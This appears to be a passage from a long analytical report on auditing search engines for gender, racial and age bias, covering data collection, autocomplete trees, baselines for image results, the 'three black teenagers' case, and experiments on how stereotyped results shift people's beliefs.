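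The researchers judged each round by its coverage, the share of browsers that saved at least one page of results. Coverage was usually above 80%, but failures were concentrated in certain browsers and types of search. In October 2020, coverage of Google's text results was 99% for Firefox but 30% for Chrome, because Google detected the automated Chrome browsers more often. In March 2021, a round with 720 browsers overloaded the researchers' server, and coverage of Google in Chrome fell from 96% for text results to 15% for images, which the browsers collected later.

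This kind of failure can create a false difference between groups. If an auditor always searches for "women" first and "men" last, an overloaded server will lose more of the results for men. Sending the queries in random order prevents this, and reporting the coverage for each group would expose it. Coverage is also a lenient measure, because it counts a browser as a success even if it saved only one page out of five.

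The Russian search engine Yandex was the most difficult. After a limited number of searches from one address, it began to show captchas, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, so the researchers collected only the first page of its text and news results. They also had each browser switch to a different search engine after every query. With six search engines and seven minutes per query, a browser returned to the same one only after 42 minutes. Each search engine therefore received fewer requests from one address, and if a machine failed, the loss was spread evenly across the search engines.

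The automated browsers didn't hover over results or return to them as a person might, and nobody outside the search companies knows whether that affects which results appear. Ulloa and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare automated searches with those of real users.

### Following autocomplete suggestions further

Autocomplete offers at most about ten suggestions at a time, which is little to base a finding on. In 2019 Ronald Robertson, Shan Jiang, David Lazer and Christo Wilson introduced recursive algorithm interrogation, which uses each suggestion as the next query. The *suggests* program uses this technique. In an example from its documentation, "abortion" leads to "abortion laws 2019", which leads to "abortion laws 2019 georgia". After four levels, an auditor has a tree of suggestions that starts from a single word.

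The tree soon branches into unrelated topics. "Abortion" also led to "abortion movie", and within 14 minutes the program was collecting "cast of unplanned wedding". An auditor has to cut off such branches and has to decide each time what still belongs to the topic.

Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, applied the technique to 55 German politicians. They searched each name alone and then with each letter from a to z added, which could produce 270 suggestions at the first level instead of ten. They followed the suggestions through eight levels and collected 21,407 from Google over two days in February 2022. They removed branches that no longer contained the politician's name, such as "wissing" for the minister Volker Wissing, which is also the name of a town. They dropped Gerd Müller because most of the suggestions were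 about the footballer with the same name.

The researchers then sorted the suggestions into three topics: politics, places and personal matters. The share of political suggestions was larger for women than for men, whereas earlier studies of the first ten suggestions had found the opposite. This is thin evidence that the bias reverses further down the tree. The p-value was 0.045, and the researchers tested many characteristics against several outcomes, so a few such results would appear by chance. Serving ministers also had more political suggestions, and the test of gender did not take office into account. If a larger share of the women on the list were ministers, that could explain the difference. The earlier studies also used only single-word suggestions and collected them over a longer period.

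The tree gives every suggestion equal weight, although far more people see the first ten than see those at the eighth level. Haak and Schaer had no data to calculate better weights. The method is therefore good for finding what a persistent user could see, but not what most users see. This could be useful for studying stereotypes where a company has cleaned up the obvious suggestions but not the deeper ones. Adding letters may also bring up suggestions for a group whose name alone produces none.

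### How search engines keep scripts out

Recursive interrogation needs many requests, and search engines try to stop programs from sending them. The *suggests* program waits about a second between requests because gitronald found that faster collection gets blocked. Hannák and colleagues gave each of their invented accounts a unique name and profile picture, and read the welcome emails, to make the accounts look less automated.

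In January 2025, Google began to require JavaScript, the programming language that makes web pages interactive, for its search engine. Google said this would help protect the service from bots and spam, according to TechCrunch's *Google begins requiring JavaScript for Google Search*. *Google Search Now Requires JavaScript* (2025) relays a report that tools for tracking websites' rankings had problems around the same time. A script that only downloads a page's text can no longer collect Google's results. A program that operates a full browser, like the one Ulloa and colleagues built, can run JavaScript, but it needs more computing power for every query. Using a full browser also has some benefit for accuracy, because Google said search results tended to be worse without JavaScript, so simple scripts may have recorded pages unlike those most people saw.

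On 19 December 2025 Google sued SerpApi, a company that collects search results automatically and sells them. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), accused SerpApi of disguising its programs and using huge networks of bots to get around security measures. She said this overrode the wishes of websites and others whose content appears in the results. A federal court dismissed the claims in July 2026. Southern (2026) reports in *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi* that the court held that blocking scrapers from public search results does not by itself make getting past the block a breach of the copyright law Google had relied on.

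Google revised its complaint, and the court dismissed it again in November but allowed Google to try once more by the end of the month. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, notes that the judge did not declare scraping lawful and that Google seems to be stopping many scrapers by other means. Those technical measures may matter more to auditors than the lawsuit, because a researcher who gets only captchas can't collect results even with a legal right to do so.

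An auditor who buys results from a company like SerpApi doesn't have to work around blocks, but has to trust the company about whether the browser was clean, where it appeared to be and exactly when it searched. Hannák and colleagues avoided search engines' official APIs because earlier research had found that they sometimes return different results from the ordinary search page. An auditor who uses either source can repeat a random sample of the queries by hand and measure how much the results overlap.

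### Letting users take part

People who search in their own browsers are less likely to run into blocks meant for scripts, and they may think of queries that wouldn't occur to a researcher. A Sikh teenager or a retired nurse, for example, may know phrases, worries and insults that are missing from an academic's list of templates. In a participatory audit, the people affected by a system help to evaluate it by their own standards, which at its fullest includes choosing the queries.

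*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) tested a more limited version in three workshops with 21 people in Glasgow. The researchers chose the queries and built their own search engine for Wikipedia articles so they would know exactly how it worked. Participants searched for "famous doctor" with two ranking programs. One matched keywords and gave poor results, while the other used a language model to judge relevance and found mostly biographies of doctors. Participants noticed that nearly all the doctors were men and that most were European. One participant also asked whether the doctors were all dead, a point that a count of gender and ethnicity would have missed.

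Participants were worse at noticing deliberate manipulation. The researchers had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to Helen Keaney's biography, which moved it from 17th place into the top five results for "Tylenol", a painkiller. Participants at first accepted the results and became suspicious only after several prompts to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues think the program's good performance on the earlier task had made people trust it. The workshops were small, most participants were under 35, and the researchers recruited them on a university campus, so the findings provide little evidence about what older people would notice.

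Participants also wanted a way to report or correct bad results, not just identify them. Autocomplete already lets users flag a suggestion, but in the interviews published by Information Matters, everyone had trouble finding the flags, and people wanted to know what happened to their reports. Even if many people used the flags, their reports would be a skewed sample, because users can't flag a missing suggestion and don't flag stereotypes they haven't noticed.

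Participants' own queries are a good starting point for an audit, but they can't replace it. If a Muslim woman reports an insulting search suggestion, a researcher can turn her query into a template, run it for other groups at the same time, and repeat it enough times to tell whether the insult appears consistently or by chance.

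## Compared with what is a search result biased?

Men make up an average of about 57.5% of the faces in Google's image results for 685 occupations, according to figures from Guilbeault and colleagues. That is 7.5 percentage points more than an equal split, but only 3.5 points more than men's share of the same occupations in US employment data. How biased the results look depends on the baseline and on how the researchers classified the faces by gender.

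### Turning faces into numbers

As in their study of age, Guilbeault and colleagues had three people judge the gender of each cropped face and used the majority answer. Cropping made it less likely that a uniform or a desk would influence the coders. Coders chose "non-binary" in only 2% of cases, and the researchers replaced those labels until every face had three that said "female" or "male". The labels record perceived gender, since nobody asked the people in the pictures what their gender was.

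In *Much Ado About Gender*, Pinney, Raj and colleagues (2023) found 73 papers on search and recommendation systems that used gender as a variable, and 62 of them treated it as binary. Most of the papers relied on self-reported gender, which auditors of image search can rarely get. Pinney and colleagues advise against using software to predict a person's gender, but they consider audits a relatively good use of gender data because auditors usually report only totals. However, an audit with only two gender labels can't detect whether a search engine leaves out non-binary people.

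The three coders agreed unanimously on 91% of the images. Guilbeault and colleagues also report a coefficient called Gwet's AC1, which allows for the agreement that guessing would produce:

AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

An AC1 of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The researchers report 0.48 and call it satisfactory, but this is hard to reconcile with unanimous agreement on 91% of faces. When three coders split two to one, one of the three pairs still agrees, so the average agreement between pairs is 0.91 + 0.09 ÷ 3 = 0.94. Two people guessing between two labels would agree about half the time, so AC1 should be about (0.94 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.88. A value of 0.48 would fit unanimous agreement on only about 61% of faces. The researchers don't explain the difference. Perhaps they calculated the two figures from different sets of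 judgements, for instance before and after removing coders who failed an attention check. They report that their results hold when they control for the level of agreement.

Random mistakes by coders would make the pictures look more balanced than they are. If 60% of the faces are men's and coders mislabel 5% of each gender, the count will show 59%. One-sided mistakes are worse because they can create a skew, as when coders in the study by Kay, Matuszek and Munson labelled dark silhouettes of firefighters as male. Guilbeault and colleagues found a larger shortage of women when they used image-recognition software instead of human coders.

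Singh, Chayko and colleagues (2019), in *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?*, checked their software by searching for "man" and "woman" and counting the results it assigned to the other gender. The error rate averaged about 2% but reached 9% for Wikipedia's pictures for "woman". The check is useful but probably too easy, since gender is likely to be clearer in a picture illustrating the word "woman" than in one of an engineer in a helmet.

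Researchers also have to decide whether to count faces or pictures. *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021) counts a picture as male if it shows only men, female if it shows only women, and neutral otherwise. A picture of nine men and one woman is neutral under this rule, but it adds nine men and one woman to a count of faces. A few crowded pictures can therefore dominate a count of faces, while counting pictures hides any imbalance within a mixed group.

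### From a score to a share of men

A simple formula converts Guilbeault and colleagues' gender score, which runs from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), into a percentage:

share of men = (1 + score) ÷ 2

| Source | Average score for 685 occupations | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| Google Images | 0.15 | 57.5% |
| US employment figures, 2019 | 0.08 | 54% |
| Google News text | 0 | Not a true share |

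The gap of 0.07 between the pictures and the employment figures equals 3.5 percentage points because the score runs from −1 to 1. Each occupation counts equally in these averages, regardless of how many people work in it, so 54% is not the share of men among all American workers. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, as with the pictures of parliaments.

The formula doesn't work for the news text because its score measures associations between words. An average of zero means that the associations with women and men balance out, not that half the workers in the news are women. The original scores ran only from −0.42 for "chairwoman" to 0.33 for "guy", and the researchers stretched the female and male sides separately. This enlarged male scores more than female ones, so it can't explain why the text looked less male than the pictures.

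### Equal numbers or real numbers?

An equal split is the obvious baseline when there are no official figures, as with "person" or "neighbour". There is also a case for using it with occupations. A girl who searches for "engineer" may be wondering whether she could become one, and today's workforce is a poor guide to that. But a page with equal numbers of men and women would mislead someone who wants to know who works in engineering now.

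Kay and colleagues used the workforce as their baseline, which treats a page of results as information that can be accurate or inaccurate. Critics can object that an accurate page repeats the inequality in the workforce. The auditor also has to choose a country and a year, and American figures are of little use for judging accuracy in India. Sometimes the choice of baseline makes little difference. *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) gives the example of US authors, where women made up 56% of actual authors but only 25% of the people in the image results, so they were badly underrepresented whether the baseline is the workforce or an even split.

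Singh and colleagues applied both baselines to the same pictures. In the summers of 2018 and 2019 they searched Bing for four occupations, first without restrictions and then on particular websites. The table shows the percentage of women, averaged over the two years.

| Occupation | US workforce | Bing, all sites | New York Times | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 79.0 | 77.0 | 45.5 | 24.5 |
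| Nurse | 89.3 | 90.5 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Computer programmer | 21.2 | 39.5 | 14.9 | 9.5 |
| Civil engineer | 14.6 | 14.5 | 39.1 | 2.5 |

Bing's unrestricted results closely matched the workforce for three of the four occupations, so they were accurate but, like the workforce, far from an equal split between women and men. In the *New York Times* pictures, women made up 39.1% of civil engineers, which is far above their share of the workforce but still below half.

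Singh and colleagues also gave websites credit for departing from the workforce in the direction of equality. Wikipedia averaged 12.2 points on this measure, and they described it as challenging stereotypes. However, the scoring is flawed because it rewards websites for overshooting equality. Wikipedia received 54.5 points for librarians because women made up 79% of the workforce but 24.5% of the pictures, which is only 3.5 points closer to an equal split. With this corrected, Wikipedia's average for the four occupations falls to about −0.5, so it was no closer to equality than the workforce. The *New York Times* still does well, with an average of about 18.6.

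Even when auditors compare results with a "real" share, they have to choose which one. For politicians, it could be the share of women among voters, candidates or elected members. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) compared image results before the 2023 Swiss elections with the lists of candidates, 42.5% of whom were women. The share of women in the pictures was only a few percentage points lower, but the gap would have been 7.5 points larger if measured against an equal split. Searches for women candidates brought up as many men as women, which is a poor result because the user asked for women.

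### What people expect and what the web contains

Public opinion is another baseline. Guilbeault and colleagues asked 2,500 people to rate, on a slider from −1 to 1, which gender they most expected to belong to each social category. Across 2,986 categories, the Google Images pictures were close to people's expectations, at 0.025 more male, and the news text was 0.084 less male. This baseline covers roles that censuses don't, such as "friend", and can be used to check whether a search engine's results would surprise its users. It is a bad standard of fairness, though, because people's expectations may themselves be stereotypes, which a page that matched them would repeat.

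Search results could also be judged by how accurately they represent the material being searched. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) attributes an early version of this idea to Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi, who argued in 2002 that a fair search neither exaggerates nor marginalises any set of items in the database. This baseline separates what the search engine adds from what was already there. But under it, a faithful copy of a prejudiced web is fair, and nobody outside Google can measure the material that Google searches.

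Grimmelmann, the law professor who wrote about the Jew Watch ranking, doubts that any such standard can determine whether a search result is biased. In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2011), he examines eight possible meanings of "neutral" search and rejects them all. For example, a search engine can't treat all websites equally, because people use it to tell websites apart. He adds that search always involves guessing what different users want, so an outside standard may impose results that users wouldn't have chosen.

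His argument is strong against a regulator who wants one correct ranking, but weaker against an auditor, who doesn't have to define neutrality. An auditor can report that 57.5% of the faces are men's, show how far that figure is from several baselines, and let readers decide which baseline matters for their purpose.

### "Three black teenagers"

In June 2016 Kabir Alli, an 18-year-old from Virginia, posted a video of himself searching Google Images for "three black teenagers" and "three white teenagers". The first search brought up police mugshots, and the second brought up smiling young people. Twitter users shared the video more than 60,000 times. Google told HuffPost UK, in the article *Three Black Teenagers*, that its image results are "a reflection of content from across the web", including how often types of images appear and how people describe them, and don't reflect its own opinions.

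The video is weak evidence of what most people saw. In *Google isn't racist*, the journalist Ross Clark reports that he repeated the search and got some mugshots but also many smiling students, including Barack Obama's daughters. The publicity also soon changed the results, which, according to Splinter's *'Black teenagers' vs. 'white teenagers'*, filled up with side-by-side comparisons from news articles about the video.

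The Guardian opinion article *The ‘three black teenagers’ search shows it is society, not Google* (2016) makes the best case for Google. The company doesn't take the photographs or write the captions. Stock photographers produce what advertisers will buy, and white people are the larger market in the United States and Britain. Some advertisers also avoid black models because they expect white customers to object. News sites publish mugshots with captions that may include words like "black teenager". The article cites a study by the campaign group Color of Change, which found that black people made up 51% of those arrested for violent crime in New York City, but their arrests received 75% of the news coverage. Software that matched queries to captions could therefore return mugshots for black teenagers and stock photographs for white teenagers without any instruction about race.

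This plausibly explains how the difference arose, but it does not show that Google merely reflected the web, because nobody had counted the web's pictures of black teenagers and compared them with the results.

Inquisitr's *Three Black Teenagers Vs. Three White Teenagers* (2016) reports that the same words brought up cheerful black teenagers on the stock photo site Shutterstock. This shows that Google had friendlier pictures to choose from, though one site isn't enough to tell how common they were.

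Search engines also select different pictures from the same web. When Magno and colleagues sent the same query to Google and Bing for the same country, the average overlap between the two sets of pictures was only 0.04 for "woman" and 0.11 for "ugly woman", where 1 means identical sets. If both engines simply reflect the web, they reflect very different parts of it. But the low overlap doesn't show that either engine adds a skew, because two different sets of pictures can contain the same proportion of mugshots.

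A further objection is that copying a prejudice can itself be discrimination. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that used a computer program to sort applications in the 1980s. The school had based the program on its earlier admissions decisions, and the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. A medical journal remarked that it was "merely reflecting that already in the system", which explained the discrimination without excusing it. The comparison with Google is imperfect, since the school was copying its own decisions and the program affected who got a place, but the case does show that finding the origin of a bias doesn't settle who should correct it.

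Noble put the point about responsibility more bluntly in a USA Today story carried by the television station KREM: "If Google is not responsible for its algorithm, who is?" In the same story, Sandvig said that companies like Google readily take responsibility for blocking content that might reduce their advertising revenue, but blame objective algorithms for subtler problems. Danny Sullivan, the founding editor of Search Engine Land, suggested a compromise in which Google could show more positive pictures for a general query such as "black teenagers" and still show mugshots to people who search for them. This would be a modest change, because only people who searched for a group and nothing else would see fewer pictures of crime.

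### Where does the skew come from?

A skewed page of results may reflect real differences in society, what people choose to publish, what users click on, or how the search engine ranks pictures. In *Quantifying Search Bias*, Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017) showed how to separate the effect of the ranking from that of the material being ranked. They studied political searches on Twitter, where they could collect both the matching tweets and the ranked results. In one week of December 2015, they gathered more than 8.2 million tweets that matched 25 queries and saved the top 20 results for each query every ten minutes.

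They scored tweets by whether the author leaned Democratic (up to 1) or Republican (down to −1). The average score of all the tweets that matched a query was its input bias. To calculate the output bias, they took the average score of the top result, the top two, the top three and so on, and then averaged those averages. This gives more weight to results near the top. The difference between the two measures is the effect of the ranking:

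ranking bias = output bias − input bias

For "Bernie Sanders", the input bias was 0.55 and the output bias 0.71, so most of the Democratic lean was already in the tweets. For "Jeb Bush", the ranking reversed the lean, from slightly Democratic in the tweets (0.09) to Republican in the top results (−0.31).

The same method would work for gender if an auditor knew which pictures were available. Suppose the web contained 100 suitable pictures of engineers, 70 of men and 30 of women. If each man scores 1 and each woman −1, the input bias is 0.4. If the first four results are three men and then a woman, the output bias is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 4, or about 0.88, so the ranking bias is about 0.48. If the woman comes first instead, the output bias is about −0.04, even though the page shows the same number of men and women. Four pictures are too few to rule out chance, so a real test would need many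 queries.

Even complete data don't fully separate the company's influence on the results from its users' influence. When Kulshrestha and colleagues ranked the tweets about Bush by retweets alone, the ranking bias was −0.46, close to the −0.40 of Twitter's own ranking. Popularity, which depends on what users share, could therefore explain much of the shift, but Twitter still decided how much weight to give it.

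Outsiders can't collect all the pictures Google chooses from, but they can change that set and compare the results. When Magno and colleagues limited searches to local websites, the share of black women rose for three African countries and fell in almost all the searches for Argentina and Australia, so the choice of websites affected the results. Singh and colleagues used Bing and the same face-labelling software for Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, and found large differences between the two sites' pictures. They warn that they can't tell whether a particular difference came from the website's content, Bing's processing or the labelling software.

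Comparisons over time can rule out some explanations. Women's share of Bing's pictures of computer programmers rose from 31% in 2018 to 48% in 2019, while women's share of programming jobs stayed at 21.2%. A change in the workforce therefore can't explain the rise, but new photographs, different clicks, a change in the ranking or noise still could. Similarly, if Google and Bing show very different shares of women for the same query at the same moment, at least part of the difference must come from how they collect or rank pictures, because society is the same for both.

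To find out why a search engine ranks pictures of male engineers first, researchers would need its list of candidate pictures before ranking, and records of what users clicked on and where each picture appeared. Clicks alone would be misleading, since people tend to click on whatever is near the top. A company could get around this by showing the same pictures in random order to a small share of users. If those users still clicked on pictures of men more often, user preferences would be part of the cause. If they didn't, the company's other ranking signals would be the more likely cause. Researchers in the European Union could try to request such records under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, but records of the experiment would exist only if the company had run it.

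## Do stereotyped results change what people believe and do?

Someone typing a question about older women may read several suggestions about ageing bodies before finishing the sentence. Roy and Ayalon list "incidental learning", which means picking up information without trying to, among the keywords of *Age and gender stereotypes reflected in google's "autocomplete" Function*. They recorded suggestions but did not study the people who read them, so their warning that suggestions may spread harmful stereotypes is a hypothesis. Baker and Potts had also left open whether suggestions increase prejudice.

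Miller and Record, in *Responsible epistemic technologies*, use autocomplete to work out who is responsible for what people learn from a search engine. They argue that search engines actively shape what people know. How much responsibility a company bears depends partly on how much its suggestions and pictures change people's beliefs. Audits cannot measure that change. To measure it, researchers have to show different results to randomly assigned groups and compare their beliefs afterwards. Most of the experiments described here used pictures of people at work.

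### How far does one page move an estimate?

Kay and colleagues asked people in the United States what percentage of workers in various occupations were women. To disguise the purpose, they also asked about education, growth and prestige. Two weeks later they invited the same people back and showed them eight pictures for an occupation they had already rated. The researchers had rearranged Google's results so that a page might show only men, only women or a mixture. Participants picked a picture for an imaginary business presentation and then answered the same questions.

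Participants' first estimates were good, since the official figures accounted for about 72% of the variation in them. After people saw the pictures, their estimates moved slightly towards the proportion of women shown. Kay and colleagues report that the pictures determined about 7% of the second estimate, which is a weight rather than a shift of seven percentage points. If a page had four women among its eight pictures instead of two, the estimate would rise by about 1.75 points (7% of the 25-point difference). A change from all men to all women would raise it by only about seven points.

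Rohrbach and colleagues found a larger effect for parliaments. They asked 304 people in the United States and 303 in Britain to estimate the share of women in the House of Representatives or the House of Commons. Participants had to view a mock page of Google pictures for at least 20 seconds before estimating again. Half of the politicians on the page were women in one version, and a tenth in the other. The pictures came from searches about the Swiss and Australian parliaments, so participants were unlikely to recognise anyone. Compared with the balanced page, the page with few women lowered estimates by 11 percentage points in the American sample and 11.6 in the British one. In another experiment, with 781 Americans, the researchers dropped the opening question in case people had anchored on their first answer, and the difference was still 11.5 points.

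The two pages differed by 40 percentage points, so each 10-point difference between the pages moved the estimate by almost three points, about four times the effect in the experiment on occupations. The effect may be larger because eight pictures of nurses are obviously a tiny sample of all nurses, whereas a page of politicians looks more like direct evidence of who sits in a parliament.

People did not assume that the pages showed the true share of women, though. After seeing the balanced page, which was half women, their average estimate was within 0.1 points of the true share, while people who saw the page with few women guessed 10.9 points too low. If estimates rise steadily with the share of women on the page, even a page that matched the true share would leave people guessing too low, but the researchers did not test one.

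Rohrbach and colleagues acknowledge that a page with one woman in ten is more extreme than the results in their own audits, so the 11-point effect is a poor estimate of what ordinary searches do.

### Trades that few people have heard of

Vlasceanu and Amodio wanted to study jobs about which people had no existing beliefs, so they chose four trades unfamiliar to most Americans: chandler (candle maker), draper (cloth seller), peruker (wig maker) and lapidary (gem cutter). The 130 people in their Study 3 first said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job. They then saw a page of pictures for each trade, which was randomly assigned to show either 90% men or 50% men. These proportions copied Google's results for "person" in countries such as Hungary and Iceland.

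Participants then answered the question again, said whether a man or a woman was more likely to be hired, and chose between a male and a female applicant. The table shows how often they chose a woman. The first column comes directly from the paper, and the other two are calculated from its test statistics. Each row has 260 answers.

| Men on the page | More likely to do the job | More likely to be hired | Participant's own choice of applicant |
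|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31% | 27% | 39% |
| 50% | 58% | 56% | 64% |

These gaps are large, but most participants had assumed that the workers were men before they saw any pictures. The balanced pages raised the share who thought of a woman by about 19 percentage points. The pages with 90% men made no clear difference (p = 0.32). Study 3 is therefore better evidence that balanced pages weaken the assumption than that skewed pages create it. Vlasceanu and Amodio suggest that the skewed pages helped maintain the assumption by reinforcing it. But the experiment had no group that saw no pictures, so it can't show whether the assumption would have lasted just as well without them.

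*Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar benefit from inclusive pictures, but in popular media rather than search results.

Study 4, with 137 people, compared pages of 90% men with pages of 70% women. This time the male-heavy pages made people about 11 points more likely to think of a man, and the female-heavy pages made them about 32 points more likely to think of a woman. Study 5, with 128 people, found a similar pattern, and participants hired women about 33 points more often after seeing pages of mostly women. The male-heavy pages resemble the stereotypes auditors worry about, and the evidence on how they change beliefs consists of one null result and one modest effect.

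Someone who has never heard of a peruker and sees nine men in ten pictures can reasonably guess that perukers are men, because the page is their only evidence. The experiments show that people learn from search results, which is a good reason to care whether the results are accurate. But they are poor evidence of how much pictures change beliefs about engineers or nurses, whom people already know a lot about. The either-or question also makes the effects look bigger, because someone whose estimate of the share of men drops from 51% to 49% gives the opposite answer.

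Participants in Study 3 may also have guessed its purpose, because everyone answered the same question shortly before and after seeing the pictures, and saw both balanced and male-heavy pages. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Kay and colleagues guarded against this better, with a two-week gap and distracting questions.

### Letting people do the searching

A page built by researchers may not resemble what Google shows, so in March 2022 Guilbeault and colleagues had people use the real search engine. They recruited a sample that matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity, and 423 people completed the task. Each person dealt with 22 occupations from a list of 54 that included geneticist, poet and trained nurse.

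One group searched Google Images and uploaded a picture of each occupation. Another group searched Google News and uploaded a written description. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated an occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

The researchers then measured the strength of these ratings regardless of direction, so a strong association with women counted the same as a strong one with men. The average strength was 0.06 (three percentage points) higher in the image group than in either of the other groups. The uploads themselves differed by much more (0.42). The effect was larger for a few occupations, including modeling. People who had read about models rated the occupation −0.32 on average, while people who had looked for pictures of models rated it −0.62.

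A stronger association between a job and a gender can be more accurate. Most nurses are women, so someone who rates nurses as more female after a search may have moved closer to the truth. The experiment is good evidence that pictures strengthen these associations, but it does not measure how often the pictures make people's beliefs less accurate.

Reading the news had no detectable effect, since the text group and the control group differed by only 0.001. However, the statistical test could rule out only differences of 0.11 or more, so text could still have as large an effect as pictures.

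Participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. A positive score means they were faster when "male" shared a key with science and "female" shared one with the liberal arts. The image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group, a statistically significant difference. The text group scored about halfway between them and did not differ significantly from either. Psychologists dispute how reliable the test is, and Guilbeault and colleagues found that its scores were less stable across their experiments than people's stated beliefs were. They call these results suggestive, which seems right.

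### The 5.46-year gap

In November 2023 Guilbeault and colleagues ran a similar experiment on age, which 459 people completed. The image group searched for pictures of occupations, uploaded one for each, and estimated the average age of people in each occupation. The control group uploaded unrelated pictures before making the same estimates. People who uploaded a picture of a woman guessed an average age 5.46 years lower than people who uploaded a picture of a man did.

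That figure is weak evidence that the pictures changed anyone's mind, because participants chose which picture to upload. Someone who already thinks of dancers as young women will probably choose a picture of a young woman and estimate that dancers are young. The picture and the estimate would then agree even if the search had no influence.

The 5.46-year figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Compared with the control group's average for the same occupation, people who uploaded an image of a woman guessed an age 1.75 years lower, and people who uploaded an image of a man guessed 0.64 years higher. Those two differences add up to 2.39 years, less than half of 5.46. Guilbeault and colleagues say they also held occupation constant when calculating the larger figure. Perhaps it still includes some differences between occupations, since people may upload images of women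 more often for jobs they associate with youth.

A better test compares people who searched for pictures of occupations with the control group, because participants were randomly assigned to the groups and people in both already linked women with youth. Control participants who thought women were most likely to do a job guessed that its workers were 2.15 years younger than did those who thought men were. Among people who had searched for pictures, the age gap between uploads of women and men was 0.84 years wider than this (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 1.5, calculated from the reported standard error).

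It still isn't a clean experiment, because it compares the gender of a chosen picture in one group with a belief about the typical worker in the other. A person can upload a picture of a female engineer while believing that most engineers are men. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning each participant a picture of a woman or a man in the same job. The existing result supports a small effect on perceived age, probably less than two years.

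### From beliefs to choices

A changed estimate matters more if people act on it. After seeing balanced search results, Vlasceanu and Amodio's participants chose women more often when picking between pictures of two applicants for an imaginary vacancy. Real employers can compare qualifications and experience, and they have to work with whomever they hire. A more realistic test would randomly vary the search results recruiters see and then record whom they invite to interview, as the résumé studies do.

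The age experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues contains less evidence about hiring than its abstract suggests. According to the abstract, searching for pictures amplifies bias in "hiring preferences". But the researchers asked only the control group, which had not searched for pictures of occupations, for the ideal age of a new employee. That group preferred older recruits in occupations they associated with men. The correlation was strong (0.58 across the 54 occupations), but it doesn't measure any effect of Google. The image group answered a different question, about whether they would hire the person in the picture they had uploaded, so the two groups' answers about hiring can't be compared.

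Rohrbach and colleagues asked participants how electable women are compared with men, on a scale from −5 to 5. They report an indirect effect of −0.17 from the page with few women (95% confidence interval −0.34 to −0.03). An indirect effect combines two steps:

indirect effect = effect of the page on the estimated share of women × link between that estimate and electability

The study randomly assigned the page each person saw, so the page's effect on estimates of how many women are in parliament is an experimental result. The link between those estimates and women's perceived electability is a correlation, because the estimates were not randomly assigned. People who think that parliament has few women may also consider women less electable for other reasons, such as a gloomy view of politics. Vlasceanu and Amodio attribute about two thirds of the effect on hiring choices to changed ideas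 of who does the job, but their calculation has the same weakness.

Even if the second step is causal, −0.17 is less than 2% of the length of the electability scale. The indirect effect on people's belief that the government listens to them was also small, at −0.19 on a five-point scale. In the experiment with 781 Americans, this effect did not appear among Republicans, although the pages changed their estimates in much the same way. Rohrbach and colleagues disclose that their article leaves out some outcomes they had planned to test in the first experiment, so the published results may make the effects look more consistent than they were.

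Kay and colleagues found that people's beliefs influence search results. When participants picked a picture for an imaginary presentation, they favoured the gender that dominates the occupation, even after the researchers allowed for how professional or competent each person looked. They also gave higher ratings to result pages that matched the stereotype, such as pages with more men for mostly male occupations. If people publish the pictures they choose, those pictures can appear in later searches. A company that uses users' ratings to judge changes to its search engine could also unintentionally favour stereotyped pages.

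### Who feels they belong?

Pictures may also affect how people see their own prospects. As part of a 2021 study, Metaxa and colleagues showed people image results for occupations, varying the proportions of women and people of colour, and asked what they thought of the occupation and whether they would feel they belonged in it. The responses depended on both the mix of people shown and the viewer's own race and gender. An average across all viewers could therefore hide an effect on people from groups the pictures leave out.

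Studies of photographs outside search engines had similar results. In one, students saw pictures of past graduating classes in a university engineering building. In another, science and engineering students looked at a mock website. Women who saw photographs of only male students reported a greater threat to their sense of belonging, self-esteem and control than men did, and the difference disappeared when the photographs included women. But the photographs had no direct effect on career intentions. Temporarily feeling out of place may be harmful in itself, but it is weak evidence that image results keep women out of engineering.

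### Do the effects last?

The direction of the main effect is fairly well supported. Three teams, working with familiar jobs, unfamiliar trades and parliaments, found that people's beliefs moved towards what the pictures showed. Rohrbach and colleagues modelled their mock pages partly on Vlasceanu and Amodio's, so their experiments are a loose replication by a separate group. The closest replications come from within one team, Guilbeault and colleagues, who ran each of their experiments twice in almost identical form and registered their plans in advance both times.

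There is much less evidence on how long the changes last. Kay, Vlasceanu, Rohrbach and their colleagues all measured beliefs immediately after people saw the pictures. In their 2022 experiment, Guilbeault and colleagues followed up after three days, but just with the implicit association test, the measure the researchers trust least. Only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group, which suggests that some effect lasted.

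Kay and colleagues refer to cultivation theory, the idea from television research that repeated viewing gradually shapes what people believe about the world. Vlasceanu and Amodio similarly expect small effects to build up over many searches. Whether the effects build up depends on how fast each one fades. Suppose each page closes 7% of the gap between a person's belief and the page. If nothing fades, ten similar pages would close about 52% of the gap (1 − 0.93¹⁰). If each effect disappears before the next search, the gap after the tenth page would be only 7% smaller than at the start, the same as after the first page.

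Neither case is realistic. People also meet engineers, watch films and see different pictures on other websites, any of which may strengthen or weaken what they learned from a search. An experiment could show people slightly different image results for several months and question them at intervals, including some time after the last search. This would be expensive, but a browser add-on could rearrange the image results while people search as they normally do.

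### What about autocomplete and religion?

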